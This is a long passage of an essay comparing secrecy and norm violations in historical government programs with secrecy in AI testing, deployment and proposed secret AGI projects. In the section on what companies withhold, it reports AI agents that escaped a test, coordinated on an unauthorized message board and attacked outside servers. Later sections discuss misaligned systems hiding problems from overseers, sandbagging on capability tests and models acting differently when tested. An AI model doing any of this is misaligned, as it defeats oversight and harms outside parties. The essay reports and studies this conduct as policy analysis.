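John Helgerson's 2004 review of the CIA's interrogations achieved much less. One likely reason is that the Justice Department had approved the interrogation techniques, whereas no known legal opinion had approved drugging strangers.

In January 1973 Helms, by then the CIA's director, ordered the destruction of the MKULTRA files, so congressional investigators in 1975 had to rely largely on the inspector general's 1963 report. Seven boxes survived because a budget office had sent them to a records center in 1970, and a CIA employee found them in 1977 while answering a freedom of information request. Their contents showed that 86 universities and other institutions had been involved, many without knowing it. But most of the papers were financial,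 so nobody can say how many people the CIA drugged. Destroying these files largely hid what had happened, unlike destroying the interrogation tapes in 2005, which led to a larger investigation.

### The NSA and its secret court

The NSA program began in October 2001 under the name Stellar Wind. It intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants and collected metadata, which records who contacted whom and when but not what they said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required a special court's approval for much of this surveillance.

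The legal review of the NSA's surveillance program was even more closed than the one for interrogation. POGO reports that John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who knew of the program, and that the NSA could not read the opinion authorizing its work. In that opinion, written in November 2001, Yoo denied that FISA contained a provision limiting wartime surveillance, although it did contain one. The president renewed the program about every 45 days, according to a joint report by five inspectors general (2009), which amounts to roughly 20 renewals by March 2004. These frequent reviews achieved little while so few people could read the legal reasoning.

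POGO also describes a case in which a leak helped correct a similar mistake. In 2010 the Office of Legal Counsel secretly approved killing Anwar al-Awlaki without discussing a statute against Americans killing other Americans abroad. After the press reported that he was on a CIA target list, a law professor pointed out the statute in a blog post. The office then wrote a longer, better-reasoned opinion, but the strike still went ahead.

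New lawyers reviewed the legal reasoning behind Stellar Wind and rejected it. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that the program was lawful. White House officials went to the hospital room of the ill attorney general, John Ashcroft, who also refused to sign. The president renewed the program anyway, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reports that Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, threatened to resign. On 19 March the president withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk. Since the public did not yet know about the program, opposition inside the government must have caused the change.

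The halt was brief. According to an internal NSA history quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), the Justice Department and the NSA immediately tried to recreate the lost authority. In July 2004 the FISA court approved the collection under a law written for tracing calls to and from particular telephones. The court meets in secret, and at that time it almost always heard only the government. In May 2006 it also approved bulk collection of domestic phone records, under a statute that let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an investigation.

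The FISA court was a real check in some respects. In 2009 one of its judges, Reggie Walton, found that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules on searching phone records since the collection began, and for several months he required case-by-case approval of searches. But nobody argued before the court against the government's reading of the statute, and the court did not write a full opinion justifying the phone program until August 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden had revealed it. A federal appeals court in New York, which heard both sides, ruled in May 2015 that the statute did not authorize the program, though a lower court had upheld it in 2013. The NSA could have internalized a reading of the law that no opponent had been able to challenge.

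After the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretaps in December 2005, Congress legalized part of the program in 2007 and did not end bulk collection of phone records until 2015. Disclosure can therefore lead elected representatives to relax a rule as well as to enforce it, but at least they then make the decision themselves.

### Biopreparat and a treaty without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not set up a body to carry out inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Without inspectors, Soviet violations were less likely to be exposed, and the veto limited the consequences if they were.

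The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that keep the treaty's official records. It nonetheless set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, disguising it as a civilian medical and agricultural organization. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

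In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but had no right to visit, and some American scientists found the official explanation plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues, whom Russia had since let into the city, settled the question in *Science* in 1994 by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Without inspection, outsiders could not prove a violation for more than a decade, even after a fatal accident in a large city.

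People inside Biopreparat provided the proof of its work. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program that year. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but the process broke down before foreigners had seen Russia's main military laboratories.

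Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret program too. President Richard Nixon had in fact renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxins in 1970. But according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which lay undiscovered in a little-used laboratory for five years. The quantity was tiny compared with the Soviet program, but American leaders did not know the CIA had kept it, and neither government could have shown the other that it was complying fully.

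Inspection might not have caught Biopreparat, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons. The United States made a similar argument in 2001, when it rejected a draft inspection protocol that it said would miss violations and expose legitimate secrets. The Soviet Union also had no free press or independent courts, so the lack of inspectors alone cannot explain the violation. But inspectors would have had a right to ask about Sverdlovsk, and Soviet leaders would have had to weigh the risk of such questions before building so large a program.

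### Why scandals are a misleading sample

All these violations are well documented because they became scandals. Bakir describes Loch Johnson's "shock" theory of intelligence oversight, in which a major scandal or failure leads to reform, and then attention lapses. If Johnson is right, investigators open the files mostly after something has gone badly wrong.

The resulting sample can be very misleading. Suppose a government runs 100 secret programs and 10 of them commit serious violations. If researchers write histories of eight of the violators and four of the other 90 programs, two-thirds of the programs they study will have committed serious violations, although the true rate is 10 percent. The other two violators will seem blameless. Researchers therefore cannot infer from famous cases how often secret programs break norms, or whether they do so more often than open ones.

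Documents from these cases are still good evidence of how secrecy worked within them. The AEC memo, for example, shows why officials withheld reports. The selection problem also affects the radiation inquiry less, because although a scandal prompted it, the committee then gathered records of thousands of other experiments, most of them probably harmless. That collection still has gaps because, according to the Clinton administration's *Openness in Government*, the government had not routinely created the records needed to account for secret programs later.

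### Stealth aircraft

A government can keep a large program secret for years without any known abuse comparable to these, as the United States did with stealth aircraft. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) describes how the aircraft manufacturer Northrop worked out in unclassified research how to shape an aircraft to reflect less radar. The government made the work a closely guarded secret in 1977. The head of Lockheed's secret projects division said that the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, had the tightest security since the atomic bomb, and the B-2 bomber had even stricter rules.

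The most important difference is probably that the secrecy protected stealth technology, which engineers could develop without hurting or deceiving research subjects or spying on anyone. Breaking such norms would have brought them almost no benefit. The people most affected were test pilots and workers, who, unlike MKULTRA's subjects, at least knew that they were involved in secret work. The secret was also partly shallow from August 1980, when the defense secretary publicly confirmed that stealth technology existed.

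Congress also had a different kind of access because aircraft programs need large sums every year, so the committees that fund the military had a reason to ask about progress and could withhold the money. Collier argues that the reporting framework that grew out of the B-2 program shows how oversight can coexist with secrecy. A 1987 statute requires the Defense Department to report annually to the congressional defense committees on its special access programs, which are the military's compartmented programs, and to notify them before starting a new one. The defense secretary can restrict the most sensitive details to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, much as the president can restrict notice of covert action. But the statute came ten years after the secrecy began, so it cannot explain why there was no known abuse in that first decade.

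Some norms did weaken in the stealth programs. Workers at the secret test base at Groom Lake, Nevada, sued in the 1990s, alleging that toxic waste burned in open pits had made them ill, and the government used the state secrets privilege to defeat the case. In January 1991 the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, cancelled the A-12, a secret stealth aircraft for the Navy, because of its cost and delays. A Navy inquiry had found that managers gave their superiors overly optimistic reports. These cases suggest that secrecy loosened norms that were inconvenient to the people running the programs, such as safe waste disposal and honest cost reporting. They had no comparable reason to violate the norms that MKULTRA and the CIA's interrogators broke.

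## What governments and companies already keep secret about AI

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any government is running a secret project to build the most advanced AI. Private companies build the leading American models, and the best-known Chinese developers are also companies. In an August letter to the Trump administration, five US senators described many Chinese models as inexpensive, widely available and easy to deploy. These facts are weak evidence of what either government might be hiding. Outsiders had no proof of Biopreparat until a defector described it, well over a decade after it began.

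The US government does openly classify other work on AI. Such work can take three forms. In classified use, an agency runs an AI system on secret work, such as choosing targets, and hides what the system did. In classified testing, officials measure what a model can do and withhold the tests or the results. In classified development, the state builds the model in secret. Use and testing usually involve a model that a company's own staff know well and that customers may also be using, so people outside the classified work have a fair chance of finding a dangerous flaw. In classified development, nobody outside the project would have seen the model.

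The US government has partly laid the groundwork for classified AI development. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, favors adapting commercial or open-source AI but lets agencies develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities "to support next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Such facilities could run purchased models as easily as train new ones, so the plan is not evidence of a secret project. The public does already know, however, that such a project is permitted.

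### The rules for government use

President Joe Biden issued the first detailed rules for AI in national security systems in October 2024, in a memorandum and a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It treated other uses as high-impact, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when that could affect their liberty. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have people who had not helped to develop the system evaluate it. Agencies also had to give the people operating a system a way to report prohibited or unsafe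 uses, though only within the agency.

Anyone could read these rules, but outsiders could not see how agencies applied them. Agencies had to keep inventories of their high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* noted that, unlike civilian agencies, they did not have to report these publicly. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies "must not be left to police themselves". Biden's arrangement partly meets Gutmann and Thompson's test for legitimate secrecy. Citizens knew the general policy and knew that it had secret details, but they had no way to review those details afterward.

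Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which apparently ended the framework and its inventories. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties. It gave officials 90 days to write the detailed policy on governance and reporting, along with a classified annex. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration had dropped concrete safeguards without putting a comparable framework in their place.

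The change made it harder for the public to hold agencies to a detailed published standard, though nobody has shown that an agency misused AI because of it. Officials may have good reasons to put rules that refer to particular weapons or intelligence sources in the classified annex, but rules there reach fewer of the people who are supposed to follow them. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 consent rules had little effect partly for that reason.

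### Testing companies' models

Classified testing predates the current administration. Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered classified evaluations of whether advanced models could help someone create chemical or biological threats, and at least one report a year to the president on tests for nuclear and radiological risk. It also told the NSA to develop classified tests of how far models could contribute to cyberattacks. The case for secrecy is obvious, since a record of which weapons questions a model answered correctly would help someone building a weapon. But the memorandum also required officials planning the chemical and biological tests to consider how to keep others from mistaking them for weapons development. The Biopreparat scientists mistakenly believed that the United States had a program matching theirs, which suggests that such mistakes are difficult to prevent when the work is secret.

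On 2 June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing these models before release. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

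The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define its central term, "covered frontier model". It also noted that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency either.

Some of the government's testing had been public, however. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier (most advanced) models. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations when officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing them until agencies had carried out the executive order. Companies would still submit models, but most of the results would stay private.

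One objection came from the president's own party. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (30 June 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish again as much as possible. Budd supported the NSA's role and took the danger of foreign theft seriously, but he pointed out that the center's published research had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. It is hard to see how hiding such findings protects the United States, though the government might reasonably withhold a detailed account of how well an American model can break into computers.

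The halt made it harder for outside researchers to check a company's statements about its model against an official result. No one has shown that the halt broke a law or that officials used it to hide a model they knew to be dangerous.

### The withheld framework

The government began restricting access to models before it had finished the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued for the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that officials had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. On 26 June Commerce restored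 access for a group of trusted partners without publishing their names or how it had chosen them. It lifted the order four days later.

In a U.S. Senate letter of 3 August 2026, Mark Warner and four other Democrats described the department's original reason as an undisclosed security concern. Officials later called it a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The senators accepted that the danger might have been real, but they asked six senior officials for an unclassified explanation of the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, which officials are responsible, and how a restriction can be appealed. They also argued that secrecy could damage security, because customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may switch to a Chinese one.

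Some members of Congress may have learned more in private than the letter suggests. Still, the senators were asking for basic information about a power already in use. They were better placed than Jane Harman was in 2003, because their letter was public from the start. They could write it because the framework was a shallow secret, in Pozen's sense.

On the day of the senators' letter, a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but added that "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House went over it the next day with several technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies under review could therefore see rules that were unavailable to their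 customers, smaller competitors and independent safety researchers.

Criticism came from across the political spectrum. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation called final agency decisions like this one "textbook public records". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent a letter urging the White House to release the framework so that Congress could use it in writing legislation. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had joined the letter. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

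Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where the government and companies share information about software vulnerabilities. The White House announced the clearinghouse in July without naming the participants or the legal basis. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". It argued that Congress cannot oversee a program without seeing its terms, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify.

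The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, Cairncross's office withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The letter came with an index that describes each record without revealing its contents. The table follows the summary of that index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

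| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order of 24 May 2026, listed as the record of legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

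The government mainly argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It adds that the names of the trusted partners come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence. A useful test here, the same one that separated stealth aircraft from the plutonium injections, is whether officials would still need to hide these records if the public fully approved of the program.

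Attackers would probably gain from learning the partners' names, because someone who wanted to steal an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would like to know which organizations had it. The Congressional Research Service raised the related concern that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. There is also a reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to look less capable than it is. But a hacker would gain very little from learning how a company can appeal or which statute officials are relying on. As with waterboarding, the government could disclose its reading of the law without disclosing the operation.

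The only record that the government listed on legal authority is the draft order, which includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel. Neither the public nor a company that the government has excluded can therefore judge the legal reasoning. This resembles how the government first handled the interrogation opinions, although the stakes for any individual are far lower here and the final executive order is public.

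The claim that the framework is classified is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified it later, only part of it may be classified, or the official may have been mistaken. A judge could resolve this by reading seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and there appears to have been none by early December.

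Congress, the courts and the public have less power over model releases as a result. But no one has shown that officials used the framework to favor a company or approve an unsafe model. Protect Democracy's strongest legal complaint is that the government has identified no statute authorizing the framework. A voluntary arrangement may not need one, but developers may not feel free to refuse, since they have seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's models offline within hours.

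### Claude and the war in Iran

Military use of AI is harder to examine, even for the company that made the model. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

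Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. But he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). A company in that position cannot tell whether a customer is respecting its terms and cannot correct errors that nobody reports to it. The strike was a catastrophe, but whether it violated the laws of war depends largely on what the attackers knew and what precautions they took. The government still holds most of the evidence on those points.

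Anthropic and the Pentagon also clashed over the company's limits on how customers may use its technology. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but on 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against the government. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) quotes the finding that the government's actions were "illegal and baseless". Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge concluded that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing the administration's position in contract talks.

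This is the clearest violation in any of these AI cases, and it happened in the open, which somewhat supports the view that leaders' decisions matter more than secrecy. But the comparison is biased in the same way as the counts of torture allegations. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could take the evidence to court. If an agency has misused Claude in a classified operation, the people harmed may not know that an AI system was involved.

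Trump's June memorandum also reduces suppliers' control over their AI systems. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or materially alter a system the military relies on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A serious argument for this is that soldiers should not lose a system in the middle of a battle because a company objects to the war. But a company that learned of an abuse could do little to stop it, whereas the FBI could at least withdraw its own agents from the CIA's interrogations.

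### What companies withhold

AI companies can also be open when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day METR and Redwood Research, independent organizations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

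The public got a detailed account within about six weeks, whereas the CIA inspector general's secret review of the interrogation program took more than a year. But OpenAI had less choice about disclosure than this comparison suggests, because the attack had an outside victim. An equally serious failure inside a company's own systems would be much easier to keep secret.

Anthropic was less open about how quickly AI is speeding up its own research. It gave METR access to internal data, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that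 publishing it could help other developers speed up their research too.

That explanation is plausible, since a rival could copy the methods that worked best. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Other experts cannot check most of the basis for METR's estimate, so they have to trust it.

METR was still able to publicly criticize Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. On 10 November, in a filing for its public share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The timing might mean that METR's criticism had an effect, but the filing does not establish that. Nor has anyone shown that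 Anthropic meant to mislead readers of the August report. The episode does show that an outsider with access to the evidence can publicly dispute a company's account, even when the company controls how much of the evidence is published.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated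 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company that lets outsiders examine its most sensitive systems needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and an employee can break those rules while raising a legitimate concern. The public has not seen the messages, so it can't tell whether OpenAI punished carelessness or dissent, and no one has proved a violation by either side. The effect on other employees is the same either way. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The CIA director's inquiry into the inspector general's office could have discouraged disagreement in a similar way.

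## Arguments about a secret national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. No such project is publicly known to have existed, so people arguing about it rely on forecasts and analogies. Much of their disagreement is about whether secrecy would keep information from foreign spies or mainly from the project's own overseers.

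### The case for a closed project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would transform the military balance, so a lead of a few months could be decisive, and that private companies could not stop a determined state from stealing the technology. Protecting it, he said, would take strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, secure workplaces and guarded data centers, all of which only a government could provide. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In his view, security alone justifies a government project, because American safety precautions no longer protect anyone once a rival has copied the model.

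Aschenbrenner also trusts the government more than a company's chief executive to control such a powerful technology. He argues that laws, courts and norms have restrained governments for centuries, and one of his examples is that generals refuse illegal orders. The CIA program weakens this argument, because the same laws and courts existed in 2002 and secrecy kept most of them from having any effect for years. Aschenbrenner partly anticipates this problem. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, thinks the country should probably not repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials.

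Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, gave oversight a larger role. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers, and concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They favored a closed project but warned that a small group could corrupt it unless checks were in place from the start. They recommended that overseers talk to the technical researchers "directly and constantly", because some companies used their policy staff to filter what the government heard. They also recommended that researchers have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.

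Those recommendations address a failure in the CIA program, in which Justice Department lawyers relied on facts from the agency they were advising. But Harris and Harris left much of the design open, including how many people must approve a major decision and which decisions count as major. They also accepted that checks slow a project down and that security requires leaders to share information with few people. If officials prioritize speed and security and postpone oversight, the project could end up secret and without oversight.

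### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made the opposing case in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He estimated that companies already took three to nine months to announce a major new capability. He predicted that leaders of an AGI project would try to hide their progress for longer because they would fear a public backlash, a shutdown and faster competition. A few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the AI was safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

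Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to tell the president about it to protect themselves. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already supports it is likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. In the CIA program, too, presidential approval of secret detention did not lead to wider scrutiny.

He sees two main dangers. The first is that the AI is misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, while the few people in charge believe it is safe. Some misaligned systems would act to keep people from noticing the problem, and a single such failure could be catastrophic once the system had broad access. The second is that the AI does what its developers want, which would give them unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might use that power to avoid answering for their earlier reckless decisions.

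Kokotajlo previously thought openness was bad for humanity because he expected announcements to make competitors race harder, and he hoped responsible people would reach AGI first. He changed his mind because he came to believe that competitors were already racing about as hard as they could, that the Chinese government would discover a secret project anyway, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. As a compromise, he proposed publishing what the latest systems can do and why their developers think they are safe, while protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

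He has since moved further toward openness. In July 2026 he and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and all AI research becomes public. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he called making all AI research public "total research transparency".

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree largely about whether strict security would keep foreign spies out. If it would, publishing a project's capabilities would give rivals something valuable. Otherwise, secrecy would mostly keep information from Congress and the public. The Manhattan Project supports Kokotajlo's view, but it is one case from the 1940s, and Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

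Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, opposed a Manhattan-style project on different grounds. They argued that satellites could easily detect it and that rivals would try to sabotage it, because superintelligence in one country's hands would threaten every other country. Sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They wrote that the plan wrongly "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). Their argument is more about war than norms, but it undermines a premise of the closed project because it implies that rivals would know the project existed even if most American legislators did not.

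Other critics propose different institutions. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) favor a public, civilian program like Apollo. They fear that secret military development would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI, as they believe the association with nuclear weapons damaged nuclear power. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave development to companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Neither proposal would automatically end secrecy, since a civilian agency or a public company can also hide what its most advanced system does.

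### Deeks's double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks examines government use of AI more broadly in *The Double Black Box* (2025). She describes national security agencies as one black box, because outsiders cannot see how they work, and AI as another, because even its users often cannot tell how it reaches a result. Patel (2025) explains how the two combine in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*. A government lawyer reviewing an operation may be unable to trace the data that a contractor used to train a system. Legislators may not learn that an AI system contributed to an intelligence report or a mistaken attack, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

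The CIA program was secret, but interrogators knew what they were doing to prisoners, and their cables and emails later let Senate staff reconstruct much of it. In a secret AI project, even full access to the records might not let investigators work out why the system behaved as it did, because its developers might not know either.

Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports an objection from the law professor Martin Lederman, who questioned whether a generally accurate AI system differs in kind from the sensitive techniques that intelligence agencies already use. A narrow tool with a measurable error rate may not. The objection is weaker for a system that can plan and might behave differently when it detects a test, because its past accuracy would be weaker evidence of how it will behave in the future.

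### How far the CIA program resembles such a project

The table compares the CIA program with the kind of project that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo describe.

| Feature | CIA interrogation program | Secret national AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity of the norm | Treaty ban and federal crime | Company policies and a few state laws, with disputed thresholds |
| Informed group | Hundreds of officials and contractors, plus foreign partners | A few hundred researchers, or a few dozen people if AI does most of the work |
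| Expertise overseers need | Some law and ordinary moral judgment | Technical knowledge that few people have |
| Visibility of sites | Small prisons that the CIA could move | Very large data centers that use a great deal of power |
| Victims | At least 119 prisoners, some of whom later testified or sued | Possibly everyone, but perhaps nobody until a serious failure |
| Reversibility | Leaders could end the program, though not undo the harm | Loss of control or a seizure of power might be permanent |

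An especially important difference is that norms for AI safety are less clear than the norm against torture. CIA lawyers had to argue that near drowning was not torture, but lawyers for an AI project might have little to argue about, because no settled rule defines how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that companies' safety policies often left their danger thresholds vague, and that Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. By contrast, American nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

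AI norms are still taking shape in public. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). These legislators had written what they considered the country's strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, yet they still had to ask for voluntary cooperation. A secret project could therefore stop new norms from developing as well as break existing ones, because Koh's process of interaction and interpretation needs people who can bring disputes to a forum.

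Adding an informed outsider may also help less than it did at Guantánamo. Alberto Mora could see that interrogators were abusing a prisoner without any technical training, but judging an AI system's safety takes expertise that many AI researchers lack. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic AI risk. Models may also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging. This could falsely reassure overseers even if every official was honest with them.

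The data centers would be much easier to find than the CIA's prisons. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted on the question agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project's energy use from its adversaries. Intelligence specialists told them that splitting the project among several sites would not solve the problem, because the communication links would be too vulnerable. But an outsider who finds a large data center still cannot tell from its size what its operators are training, what the tests have found or who may order a halt. The project could therefore be a shallow secret and still conceal any violation, as Condon argued about illegal conduct in general.

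Without identifiable victims, a secret AI project would face fewer of the checks that eventually worked against the CIA. The CIA's prisoners gave the Red Cross matching accounts of their treatment, sued in several countries and challenged their confessions at Guantánamo. People who live with a higher risk of catastrophe because a project skipped a test have no comparable experience to report. They would also struggle to sue, because American courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury.

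Late disclosure could be useless if the harm is irreversible. The Senate released its summary 12 years after the first waterboarding, which was still in time to support a new law. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* argues that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so exposure does not prove that they failed. An AI project might need to stay hidden for only a few months, until its leaders had deployed a system that nobody else could stop.

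### How likely someone would be to disclose it

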